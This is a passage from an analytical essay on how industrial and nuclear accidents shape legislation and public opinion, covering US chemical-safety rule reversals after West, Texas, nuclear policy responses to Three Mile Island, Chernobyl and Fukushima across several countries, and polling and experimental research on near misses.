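| *Exxon Valdez* | Oiled beaches and wildlife in a place they thought of as wilderness | Bills that both chambers had debated for years | Oil and shipping companies, mostly on the terms |
| Deepwater Horizon | Live video of the leak; oil along the Gulf coast | A climate bill that expanded drilling; a safety bill written during the spill | Most Republicans, the oil industry and some Democrats from oil states |
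| East Palestine | A black cloud over a small town | A bill assembled within four weeks, partly from older union demands | The freight railways and many Republicans |

The pattern suggests that an accident does more to help supporters of a law settle their differences than to overcome opposition to having a law at all. In 1989, one chamber could get a bill it already broadly supported by conceding a point. In 2010 and 2023, supporters had little to offer that would have won over their opponents.

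A serious alternative explanation is that American politics became much more partisan between 1989 and 2010, so the later accidents might have failed to produce laws regardless of which proposals were ready. The aviation cases are evidence against a strong version of this view, since Congress finished passing the act that followed the Colgan crash on the same day the House voted on drilling. But both explanations could be true, because airline safety had no organised opposition comparable to the oil industry's.

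### A rule that successive governments wrote and removed

On April 17, 2013, a fire broke out at a fertiliser business in West, Texas. About twenty minutes later, it set off ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode when it gets hot enough. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of whom had come to fight the fire, and wrecked schools, homes and a nursing home. The damage was visible, and it was easy to understand how close the houses and classrooms were to the store.

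Congress held hearings but passed no legislation. Fertiliser dealers and chemical companies opposed new mandates, and Texas politicians were mostly wary of federal regulation. President Obama instead issued an executive order on August 1, less than four months after the explosion, telling EPA, the workplace safety agency OSHA and other departments to improve safety at chemical plants.

On January 13, 2017, three years and nine months after the explosion at West, EPA published amendments to the Risk Management Program, the prevention rules that Congress had ordered in 1990. Refineries, chemical plants and paper mills would have to study whether they could use safer technology. Some companies would need outside auditors after an accident, and all would have to share more information with the public and local emergency services. The amendments did not add ammonium nitrate, the chemical that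 killed people at West, to the list of regulated chemicals. The fertiliser business there had been covered by the rules because it stored ammonia.

By then the industry had a good opportunity to contain pressure for new rules. In May 2016 federal investigators had announced that someone set the fire at West deliberately, and companies argued that the government could no longer use the explosion to justify rules on accidents. This argument was incomplete because, whoever started the fire, the fertiliser exploded as a result of how and where the business stored it. The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, had criticised that storage.

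EPA had also given companies until 2021 or 2022 to comply. President Trump took office a week after the agency published the amendments, and his administration delayed them, then removed most of them in December 2019. According to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), most of the 2017 provisions "never went into effect." One exception was a duty to coordinate with local emergency services, which applied from 2018 (Mondaq, *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, 2026).

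The Biden administration restored many of the requirements in March 2024 and extended some of them, so that certain refineries and chemical plants would have to adopt at least one safer measure as well as study the options. But companies had until May 10, 2027, to comply with most of the rule, and Trump returned to office in January 2025. In February 2026 EPA proposed to undo much of it. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) counts this as the fourth proposal to change the programme in ten years.

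| Date | Government | Step | Main provisions apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1996 | Clinton | Original prevention rules | 1999 |
| January 2017 | Obama | Adds safer-technology studies, outside audits and public information | 2021–2022 |
| December 2019 | Trump | Removes most of the 2017 additions | On publication |
| March 2024 | Biden | Restores many of them and adds others | May 2027 |
| February 2026 | Trump | Proposes to remove or narrow most of the 2024 additions | Not yet final |

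The new proposal would require the safer-technology study only for newly built processes. EPA would either drop the requirement for outside audits or keep it only for facilities with two accidents in five years. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) notes that the proposal would also remove provisions on workers' authority to stop dangerous work, and that companies would no longer have to record why they rejected a safety recommendation.

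EPA's case for the rollback has some merit. Mondaq's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026) reports that reportable accidents at regulated plants fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, a period in which hardly any of the 2017 requirements applied. That is fair evidence that plants were improving under the older rules. It is much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes, which would barely affect a count of all accidents, and it can't show whether the new requirements would have sped up the improvement.

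The costs are easier to see than the benefits, as Downs would have predicted. EPA expects the rollback to save companies a net $235 million to $240 million a year, and the largest item, nearly $169 million, is the cost of installing safer technology. The harm is real but scattered. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, published by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the rollback, counts more than 2,800 incidents and 113 deaths reported by companies since 2004, or about five deaths a year. Figures like these are an indicator, and few people outside the field know them.

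EPA had received about 31,000 comments when the consultation closed in May 2026, and Spencer Fane's lawyers expected a final rule late in the year. The agency does not appear to have issued one by the beginning of December, so the 2024 rule still stands, with most of its deadlines five months away. EPA has adopted the safer-technology requirement twice, first under the order that followed the West explosion and then under President Biden's broader 2021 order on health and the environment. If it finishes the new rule before the deadlines, existing plants will never have had to comply with the requirement.

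The long deadlines made this possible. Companies have little reason to defend a rule they haven't yet spent money on, and a new government can cancel it before anyone can measure whether it works. By contrast, no administration has removed the 1996 core of the programme, which Congress required by statute and plants have followed since 1999.

State legislatures can reverse themselves even faster. In January 2014 a tank leaked an industrial chemical into the river that supplied drinking water to about 300,000 people around Charleston, West Virginia. Legislators passed a law on storage tanks within two months. A year later they exempted most of the tanks from its full requirements.

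Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in the same 1990 statute and modelled it on the NTSB, but the board did not begin work until 1998. WTOP News reports that it has fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million. It has made more than 1,000 recommendations, which companies and regulators are free to decline. The White House wants to abolish the board, arguing that it duplicates the work of EPA and OSHA. But those agencies mainly check whether a company broke existing rules, while the board can look for causes that no rule covers.

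On May 26, 2026, a tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people, as many as died on the Deepwater Horizon. In the same period, an accident at an aerospace plastics plant in California forced tens of thousands of people from their homes, according to Common Dreams' *Profits Over Safety*. Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* reports that the House Appropriations Committee was about to consider cutting the board's budget from $14.4 million to about $8.2 million. A committee member who represented Longview promised to fight for the money, and the committee approved $14 million, in line with the previous year's budget, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026). The Longview deaths probably helped to save the board's budget in committee, but EPA did not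 withdraw its proposal.

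## Case histories of nuclear accidents in several countries

If an oil spill or chemical accident changes the law, it mostly does so in the country where it happens. A reactor accident also affects governments thousands of miles away, because about thirty countries run reactors and people there wonder whether one could happen at home. Comparing how those governments responded helps separate the effect of the accident from the effect of each country's politics.

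### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, pumps stopped at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape, but the control panel indicated that the valve had closed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the operators did not realise the core was losing water and cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted. The roughly two million people in the area received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and later studies found no detectable health effects.

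Victor Gilinsky, one of the five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), described failures by both the plant's operator and the NRC in *The impact of Three Mile Island* in January 1980. The company did not tell the NRC on the first day about dangerously high temperatures or a hydrogen explosion inside the reactor building. The NRC had also ignored the warning from a similar event at another plant about a year earlier. That near miss provided all the technical information a regulator needed, but it frightened nobody outside the plant.

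President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979, seven months after the accident. Its members concluded that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if people had made fewer mistakes, and they blamed the company's training and the regulator's attitudes as well as the operators. Their boldest proposal was to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter and Congress kept the five commissioners but gave the chairman more power. The members considered recommending a halt to new construction permits, but no version won a majority.

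The NRC could do much of the rest under its existing powers. It stopped issuing licences until February 1980 while its staff dealt with the accident. It then required better control-room instruments, stricter training and regular emergency drills. It also stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, expanding a programme that Congress had authorised in 1977. In June 1980 Congress made an emergency plan a condition of a licence.

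The industry also began to police itself. The Kemeny Commission had urged companies to set their own standards of excellence, and within nine months of the accident they formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. INPO sends teams, partly drawn from other companies, to inspect and rate each plant. The public doesn't see the ratings, but the chief executives of the other companies do, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums. Companies had a strong reason to accept this, since a second accident at any plant could have led the government to close all of them.

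INPO also depended less on public attention than the NRC did. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how a Republican Congress targeted the stricter regulation in the 1990s, when few voters were thinking about reactors.

### An accident that both sides claimed

Reactor designers use several barriers so that if one fails, another still holds back the radiation, an approach called defence in depth. At Three Mile Island the valve, the instruments and the operators all failed, but the containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. Supporters of nuclear power could therefore say the design had passed a severe test. In a new preface to *The Health Hazards of Not Going Nuclear*, the nuclear advocate Petr Beckmann called the accident "history's only major disaster with a toll of zero dead, zero injured" and invited readers to treat it as an experiment that had confirmed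 his book. The World Nuclear Association, an industry group, still argues in *Nuclear Power in the USA* that the accident validated the conservative design of Western reactors.

Critics had no victims to point to and could talk only about what might have happened. The official inquiry into Three Mile Island, the Kemeny report, did not settle the matter. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, William Lanouette compared the report to the Bible, in which readers can find almost any message they want. A utility executive read it as advice to proceed with caution, while an anti-nuclear campaigner read it as a "blistering indictment" of the industry and the NRC.

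Beckmann's argument has a weakness that nobody could examine at the time. The containment held, but that alone doesn't show how much margin was left. Workers did not lift the top off the reactor vessel until July 1984, and engineers established only later in the decade that about half the core had melted and some of it had flowed to the bottom of the vessel. The industry could count the vessel's survival as another success, but the accident had been much worse than most people believed in 1979. Congress had moved on before the best evidence of how close the accident came to disaster was available.

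### Did the accident end American reactor building?

Within hours of the Three Mile Island accident, a New England utility's chief environmentalist predicted "the end of nuclear power", according to Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, published a year later. Many people still hold a version of this view. In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet and that without it the country could have avoided some 55 billion tons of carbon dioxide emissions and 2.3 million premature deaths.

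Reactor orders don't support so large an effect. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 and, according to a *Business Week* report that Gilinsky quotes, none in 1978. He thought the main cause was the rise in oil prices in 1973 and 1974, which made energy more expensive and roughly halved the yearly growth in electricity use. Utilities that had planned for growth of 7 percent a year no longer needed so many power stations. They cancelled or postponed their most recent orders first, and many of those were for reactors. According to the World Nuclear Association, no company started building a reactor in the United States between 1977 and 2013, so construction starts had stopped two years before the accident.

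Poberejsky and Gex start from the goal of 1,000 plants by 2000. By Gilinsky's account, forecasters had already abandoned such figures. In the early 1970s, government and industry had predicted six times as much capacity for 2000 as looked likely by the end of the decade. Nobody was going to order those extra reactors, so an accident can't have prevented their construction.

Regulation had also changed before the accident. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, dates the turning point to about 1970. In 1971 opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a court ruling that the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had to prepare its own assessments of reactors' environmental effects. Licensing stopped for eighteen months. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 14 months for reactors approved before the ruling to 40 months for those with applications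 pending when it came. Benson doesn't attribute all of the increase to the ruling, since reviews were already getting longer in the late 1960s.

Public hearings in 1972 and 1973 on emergency cooling systems damaged the Atomic Energy Commission's reputation, because critics accused it of intimidating its own engineers who had doubts. Congress split the agency, and in 1977 it abolished the joint committee that had protected the industry. No accident forced these changes, and they may have made reactors safer. Benson found that a 1 percent longer review for an operating licence was associated with about 0.4 percent fewer reported safety incidents later, though he warns that his data can't establish cause and effect.

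This evidence mostly supports Baumgartner and Jones, who judged the programme effectively dead by 1974. The date is a little early, since utilities were still ordering reactors that year, but they later cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1974. Baumgartner and Jones's account of public opinion is less well supported. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), an outline of their book, they wrote that by the mid-1970s Americans were firmly convinced that nuclear power was dangerous, but most polls showed majorities in favour of building more reactors until the accident.

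The Three Mile Island accident probably mainly hurt reactors already under construction. New safety requirements meant redesigning half-finished plants, and high interest rates made each year of delay more expensive. Utilities abandoned dozens of projects in the early 1980s, though Benson also blames low demand and costs far over budget. Even so, more than 100 reactors had entered service by 1990, and nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from about 13 percent in 1978 to about 20 percent. Gilinsky wrote that the accident shifted the burden of proof from people who thought reactors unsafe to people who thought them safe. His account of the political effect is more modest than the popular one and more convincing.

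### Chernobyl and two treaties in five months

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and burned for days, spreading radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government evacuated about 116,000 people that year but did not at first tell other countries about the accident. On April 28, workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden detected unusual radiation and initially suspected their own reactor. That evening, after Swedish officials questioned them, the Soviet authorities admitted there had been an accident.

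After Chernobyl, Western companies couldn't claim that the safety systems had worked, so they argued that no Western country would have licensed such a reactor, which had no full containment building. The argument was largely true, and it helped keep the dispute about Soviet engineering separate from the one about reactors at home.

Every government could agree, however, that the secrecy was a problem. On September 26, five months after the explosion, a special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One requires a country to notify others without delay of a nuclear accident whose effects may cross a border, and to say where and when it happened and what may have escaped. The other sets out how countries ask for and provide help in an emergency. The notification convention took effect in October 1986 and the assistance convention in February 1987.

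Governments could move this fast because the IAEA, a United Nations-affiliated body in Vienna, already existed. The Soviet Union and the United States were both members, so nobody had to decide who would host the talks or attend them, which might have taken months during the Cold War. The agency also employed nuclear engineers and treaty lawyers.

The text of the two conventions was also partly ready. After Three Mile Island, the IAEA and national experts had written voluntary guidelines for helping other countries after an accident and for warning them about one, published in 1984 and 1985. Governments had been unwilling to make them binding. In July 1986 experts from about sixty countries met in Vienna and finished drafts of both conventions in four weeks.

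It also helped that Mikhail Gorbachev, under pressure over the cover-up, had proposed an international warning system in a televised speech on May 14, so the country most at fault was not resisting. The conventions were also easy to accept because they don't require any government to close or alter a reactor, they set no deadline in hours for a warning, and they carry no penalties.

Governments took much longer to agree on a treaty on the safety of the reactors themselves. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. The IAEA was stronger after the Fukushima disaster in 2011 than it had been in 1986, but its members agreed only on a voluntary action plan. Switzerland then proposed amending the 1994 convention to require countries to upgrade existing reactors, but in February 2015 governments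 adopted a non-binding declaration instead. An agency with experts and members from both sides can therefore speed up an agreement that governments already want, but it doesn't make them accept an expensive one.

### Two accidents and one Swedish compromise

In Sweden, Three Mile Island had a larger effect on policy than Chernobyl did, even though the first did no harm there and the second contaminated pasture, forests and reindeer herds.

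When the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, Sweden was less than six months from a general election, and nuclear power had divided its parties for years. A week later the Social Democrats, then in opposition, dropped their resistance to a referendum. Swedes voted in March 1980 on three options, all of which called for giving up nuclear power eventually. Parliament then decided to finish the twelve planned reactors and close them all by 2010.

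The Chernobyl accident happened seven months after a Swedish election, when a compromise on nuclear power was already in place. The Social Democratic government examined whether to close reactors sooner than agreed, and in 1988 parliament decided to shut one in 1995 and another in 1996. In 1991 the Social Democrats and two other parties dropped those dates because they were worried about electricity prices and industrial jobs.

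Daniel Nohrstedt, who later led the 85-country study of natural disasters, examined both episodes, the second in *The Politics of Crisis Policymaking* (2008). He used the advocacy coalition framework, in which alliances of politicians, officials and interest groups with shared beliefs compete over a policy for a decade or more. Swedish politicians learned little about their own reactors from either accident. Nohrstedt attributed the decision to hold a referendum mainly to the party leaders' wish to keep the issue out of the campaign and their own members united. He explained the response to Chernobyl mostly by political calculation and the strength of the existing coalitions.

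Sweden closed six of its twelve reactors between 1999 and 2020. The other six still run, and the government now wants more. Since January 2024, Swedish law has no longer limited the number of reactors to ten or restricted new ones to existing sites, and in 2025 parliament approved state support for companies that build new reactors.

### Germany after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down over the next few days. On March 14 Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium in Germany. State governments ordered the seven oldest working reactors to shut down, and an eighth was already out of service. On June 30 the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted 513 to 79 to close those eight for good and the other nine in stages by the end of 2022. The law took effect on August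 6, less than five months after the tsunami.

Germany had already passed a law to phase out its reactors. Within six weeks of Chernobyl, Chancellor Helmut Kohl's government created an environment ministry, but it kept the reactors running. In August 1986 the opposition Social Democrats adopted a policy of leaving nuclear power, which they could not act on until they formed a government with the Greens in 1998. That government reached an agreement with the power companies in 2000, and a 2002 law banned new reactors and limited each existing one to a quota of electricity equal to roughly 32 years of operation. The last would have closed in the early 2020s.

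Merkel's coalition of conservatives and liberals kept the ban on new reactors but extended the lives of the existing ones by twelve years on average. The Bundestag approved the extension in October 2010, less than five months before the tsunami. The opposition parties promised to repeal it. The government had avoided a vote in the upper house, where it lacked a majority, and several states had challenged this in the constitutional court.

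So in March 2011 Merkel was defending a new and unpopular policy that might not survive the next election or the court. Baden-Württemberg, a rich state that her party had governed for 58 years, was due to vote on March 27. Its voters elected the country's first Green state premier despite the moratorium.

Merkel received conflicting advice. Germany's reactor safety commission reported in May 2011 that the country's reactors were fairly robust, though few could withstand the crash of a large airliner. An ethics commission of scientists, clergy and politicians recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. Merkel said that Fukushima had changed her mind about the risk because it had happened in a highly developed country. She may have been sincere, but she could act quickly because a phase-out law already existed. Parliament mostly had to restore a policy that the power companies had accepted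 before, with fixed closing dates instead of production quotas.

The German government's speed left its decisions open to legal challenge. It had relied on a clause in the Atomic Energy Act meant for dangerous plants, and in 2013 a court in Hesse ruled the order to shut the Biblis reactors unlawful, partly because officials had not given the owner a hearing. In 2016 the constitutional court found that some companies deserved compensation for the 2011 phase-out law, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion.

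After Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the German government let the last three reactors run a few months beyond the deadline, and they closed on April 15, 2023. In January 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a conservative, called the phase-out a serious strategic mistake, but he governs with the Social Democrats and has not moved to reverse it. The owners are dismantling the plants, so a new law would not bring them back quickly.

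### Countries that kept their reactors

Birkland notes that Fukushima revived the debate over nuclear power in the United States and Europe but that countries drew different conclusions from it. Britain's conclusion was almost the opposite of Germany's. The energy secretary, Chris Huhne, whose party had opposed new reactors, asked the chief nuclear inspector, Mike Weightman, to review the accident's lessons. Weightman found no reason to curtail the operation of British plants. On July 18, less than three weeks after the Bundestag's vote, the House of Commons approved a planning statement that named eight sites for new reactors.

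Officials had drafted the British statement before the tsunami. Labour had decided in 2008 to support new reactors, the Conservatives agreed, and Huhne's Liberal Democrats had accepted a coalition deal that let them abstain, so no large party offered voters an alternative. The government approved a new plant at Hinkley Point in 2016 and the financing of another at Sizewell in July 2025, and both were under construction in 2026.

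In the United States, the NRC set up a task force after the Fukushima accident and issued its first requirements on March 12, 2012, a year and a day after the tsunami, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2021). Plants had to keep portable equipment that could cool a reactor after a long loss of power, and reactors of the Fukushima type needed stronger vents. A month earlier, the commissioners had voted four to one to license two new reactors in Georgia. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against because the licence did not require the company to make the changes the task force had recommended. At the end of March, the commissioners licensed two more reactors in South Carolina, which the owners abandoned half-built in 2017.

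Owners closed thirteen American reactors between 2013 and 2022, mostly for economic reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) attributes seven closures to competition in wholesale electricity markets, three to expensive repairs and three to agreements with state regulators. Policy has since become friendlier to nuclear power. Congress passed a law in 2024 to make licensing more efficient, and President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear energy in May 2025. The United States has 94 licensed reactors, and owners plan to restart three that had closed. One is the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Microsoft has agreed to buy its electricity.

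Japan itself passed no law to abandon nuclear power after the Fukushima accident, but its reactors shut down anyway. Each reactor must stop for inspection about every thirteen months, and by custom its operator seeks the local governor's consent before restarting it. After the accident governors withheld their consent, so reactors stayed shut after their inspections, and the last one stopped in May 2012. Two restarted that summer, but from September 2013 Japan had no reactor running for almost two years.

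In September 2012 the Japanese government adopted a goal of ending nuclear power by the 2030s, though the cabinet stopped short of fully endorsing it. The ruling party lost the December election heavily to the Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed for most of the years when Japan built its reactors. The Liberal Democrats wanted to restart the reactors under a new regulator. In February 2025 the government dropped its commitment to reduce dependence on nuclear power as far as possible and set a target for nuclear power to supply about 20 percent of electricity in 2040. Early in 2026 the company that owns Fukushima Daiichi restarted a reactor at another site, its first restart since the accident.

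| Country | Policy just before Fukushima | Response by the end of 2012 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Ban on new reactors; contested extension for existing ones | Eight reactors closed; phase-out by 2022 in law | No reactors running since April 2023 |
| Britain | Cross-party support for new reactors; planning statement drafted | Safety review; eight sites approved | Two large plants under construction |
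| United States | Financial support for new reactors | New safety requirements; four reactors licensed | 94 licensed reactors; three closed ones due to restart |
| Japan | Plan to supply about half of electricity from reactors by 2030 | Almost all reactors idle; goal of ending nuclear power by the 2030s | Gradual restarts; target of about 20 percent by 2040 |

### Why the same accident had different results

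The countries differed most in the policies that influential people had worked out before the accidents. After Fukushima, German politicians had a phase-out law to restore, while British ministers had a list of sites for new reactors. Their governments had the same information about the accident, since Fukushima's operators and regulators published it to everyone. The response also did not depend on how much harm a country suffered. Germany received almost no fallout from Japan but passed the strictest law, and Sweden did more after Three Mile Island than after Chernobyl.

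Japan and Germany differed in energy supply as well as politics. Japan imports most of its fuel and has no power lines to its neighbours, so giving up reactors meant buying a lot of gas by sea. Germany had its own coal and could trade electricity with the countries around it. This made a phase-out cheaper for Germany, and four countries are too few to separate the effect of energy supply from that of party politics. The Swedish comparison helps because the country's geography was the same in both years, although its reactor fleet had grown and was therefore more expensive to close.

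How much the accident changed also depends on the baseline. Under the law in force on the day of the tsunami, the last German reactor would probably have closed in the mid-2030s, so Fukushima brought the end of German nuclear power forward by more than a decade. Compared with the 2002 law, the accident closed several old reactors a few years early and made almost no difference to the last ones. On this longer view, Germany resumed a policy, begun after Chernobyl, that a government had interrupted for a few months.

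The laws in force would not have been enough to predict this. In February 2011 German law favoured longer lives for reactors, and in October 2018 American law favoured more delegation to Boeing. Both laws were only months old and had organised critics who already had an alternative. British policy on reactors was also fairly new in 2011, but no party close to power wanted to reverse it.

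## Surveys and experiments on how accidents and near misses change opinion

Governments reacted very differently to Fukushima, but support for nuclear power fell in nearly every country that pollsters surveyed in the following weeks. Some of the falls were small or brief. Researchers find it hard to measure how much of such a fall an accident causes, because pollsters have rarely asked the right question just before it.

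### American opinion since 1977

Since 1977, CBS News pollsters, at first working with the *New York Times*, have asked national samples of Americans whether they approve of building more nuclear power plants. In the polls below, approval was lowest after accidents.

| Poll | Approve |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 69% |
| April 1979, just after Three Mile Island | 46% |
| 1986, just after Chernobyl | 34% |
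| 2008 | 57% |
| March 2011, just after Fukushima | 43% |

The 23-point difference between 1977 and 1979 overstates the effect of Three Mile Island, since nearly two years passed between the polls and the dispute over reactor safety was already under way. Chernobyl's share of the next fall in support is even harder to estimate, because American utilities abandoned dozens of reactor projects in the intervening years. Opinion stayed unfavourable for a long time after 1986, both in the United States and elsewhere. Wouter Poortinga, a researcher quoted by PoliticsHome, said that Chernobyl had led to long-term opposition to nuclear power.

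Gallup, another American pollster, surveyed Americans in early March 2011, days before the Fukushima accident, and found that 57 percent favoured nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity. A year later the figure was again 57 percent. CBS News and Gallup asked different questions, but support most likely dropped sharply in March 2011 and recovered within a year. Gallup's figure fell to 44 percent in 2016, when there had been no recent accident and natural gas was cheap, and was back up to 61 percent by 2025. Energy prices may therefore have affected American opinion at least as much as Fukushima did.

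The Deepwater Horizon spill also changed opinion only briefly. In March 2010, 43 percent of Americans told Gallup that protecting the environment should take priority over developing energy supplies. In late May, with oil still flowing into the Gulf of Mexico, 55 percent did. By March 2011, the share had fallen to 41 percent. The Senate dropped its safety bill in August 2010, when opinion may still have favored it.

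### Comparing countries after Fukushima

The widest survey of opinion after Fukushima was by WIN-Gallup International, a polling network not connected with the American firm Gallup. Its members interviewed people in 47 countries between March 21 and April 10, 2011. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) analysed the answers of 23,331 people in 41 of those countries. Support for nuclear power fell from 51 percent to 46.5 percent.

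The "before" figure is based on people's recollections. Interviewers asked people for their current view, then whether they had heard of the earthquake and the nuclear accident, and then what they had thought beforehand. Latré and colleagues suspect that this order made people exaggerate how much their views had changed. They also counted only people who changed sides, so the 4.5 points exclude anyone who went from mild to strong opposition.

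Their statistical model estimates a much larger effect, an odds ratio of 0.38, which means that the accident cut a person's odds of supporting nuclear power by 62 percent. If that applied to the population as a whole, support would have fallen from 51 percent to about 28 percent. But the ratio describes the odds for one individual, and most people were so firmly on one side that even a large change in their odds did not change their answer.

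Comparing countries helps separate an accident's effect from whatever else was happening at the time. If support falls by 14 points in a country near the accident and by 2 points in a distant one, a worldwide change, such as a rise in the oil price, might explain a 2-point fall in both. The extra 12 points are probably due to being close to the accident. The method works less well for Fukushima than for a local accident because people everywhere watched it on television. Distant countries were also affected, so the comparison measures only the additional effect of being near.

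Support dropped by 15 points in Bangladesh, 14 in China and 12 in South Korea, but by only 1 in Colombia. The analysis excludes Japan because the accident happened there. In the same poll, Japanese support fell from 62 to 39 percent. Latré and colleagues concluded that opinion changed more in countries closer to Japan. Kim and two co-authors had reached the opposite conclusion from the same poll in 2013. Latré and colleagues attribute the difference to their own statistical models, which they consider more suitable.

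Even the newer result depends on a few countries. When Latré and colleagues removed China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam, distance no longer had a significant effect. People in those places had more reason to fear radiation, but their governments were also expanding nuclear power or planning to start. Support there had also been unusually high, at 87 percent in South Korea, so more people could change sides. Among the 41 countries, support fell most in Iraq, by 19 points, although Iraq is thousands of miles from Japan and had no nuclear power stations.

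Support also fell more in countries that were building reactors, but that result disappears when China and Russia are excluded. Neither already having reactors nor press freedom on its own made a significant difference. The researchers dropped Morocco because support there apparently rose by 20 points after the accident, a sign of how unreliable quick polls can be. The survey is good evidence that Fukushima reduced support in most countries, but it doesn't reliably explain why some changed more than others.

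People close to an accident may become more favourable to the technology. Latré and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Bishop, which found that after the Deepwater Horizon spill, people in areas that depended on the oil industry became more favourable to drilling than people elsewhere. In such a case, exposure to the harm and dependence on the industry push opinion in opposite directions, and a simple comparison of near and far places would hide both effects.

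### Following the same people through 2011

In a panel study, researchers question the same people before and after an event, so they don't have to rely on people's memories of their earlier opinions. Swiss researchers happened to have surveyed opinion on nuclear power in autumn 2010. *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Visschers and Siegrist, 2013) compares the answers that 790 people gave five months before Fukushima and directly after it. *Acceptance of nuclear power* (Siegrist and Visschers, 2013) reports three postal surveys of the same 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland, in autumn 2010, March 2011 and October 2011.

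The accident made people less willing to accept nuclear power, but the average change was moderate. Both before and after the accident, people who trusted those responsible for the plants saw more benefits and fewer risks, and accepted the plants more readily. Many people therefore interpreted the accident through opinions they already held.

The two studies appear to draw on the same panel. If they do, about four in ten people who answered in March did not answer in October, and those who did may have cared more about the subject. The Swiss panel also has no unexposed group. In May 2011 the Swiss government announced that it would phase out nuclear power, so opinions in October reflect that decision and the debate over it as well as the accident.

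Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller (2014), in *Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power*, interviewed people by telephone about 15 months before the accident and again about 20 months after it. By the second interview, some former supporters had become opponents or were undecided, which suggests that not every change wore off within a year. With nearly three years between interviews, though, other causes could also have changed people's views.

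*Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* reports that the Swiss media continued to cover the drawbacks of nuclear power heavily, while coverage of its benefits recovered to about the level before the accident. The paper also notes that studies conducted right after the accident could not show how opinion developed later.

Acceptance can also recover unevenly. *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* reports surveys done in one part of China before Fukushima, shortly after it, and again three years later. By then, the people whose acceptance had fallen most had also recovered a great deal. But opposition to a nuclear power station in people's own city was still higher than before the accident, and people had become less tolerant of serious incidents. A government could reasonably conclude from such results that the public would accept its national programme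 again, then meet strong resistance at each proposed site.

British support for nuclear power fell little after Fukushima. Poortinga and his colleagues had expected this support, which he described as "reluctant acceptance", to collapse. He thought one possible reason it didn't was that people blamed the earthquake and tsunami, which they considered unlikely in Britain. The official Japanese inquiry had called the accident man-made, so the British public could have drawn a less comforting conclusion.

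### What people learn from a near miss

These accidents all released radiation or oil, but many warnings come from events that stop short of serious harm. Psychological research suggests that people may become less careful after such near misses. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision making at Georgetown University, have led most of this research.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and people who worked for NASA to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure, although only chance separated the near miss from the failure. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not.

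Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) likewise found that people who learned of earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. Newswise reported that the effect appeared among professional risk experts as well as the general public.

An accident that ends harmlessly can be a good reason to think accidents are less likely to become disasters, but it is a mistake to ignore what it shows about how often accidents happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks it equally likely that one reactor accident in ten or one in two becomes a disaster, which averages to 30 percent. After a harmless accident, the lower figure becomes more plausible and the average falls to about 24 percent. But if the accident also leads the person to raise their estimate of the yearly chance of an accident from 2 percent to 4 percent, the yearly chance of a disaster rises from 0.6 percent to nearly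 1 percent.

A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports experiments on hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling. People took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but were more likely to protect themselves if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. For example, a household that remembers the last hurricane leaving its roof intact may be less likely to evacuate than one that remembers a tree falling a few feet from the bedroom.

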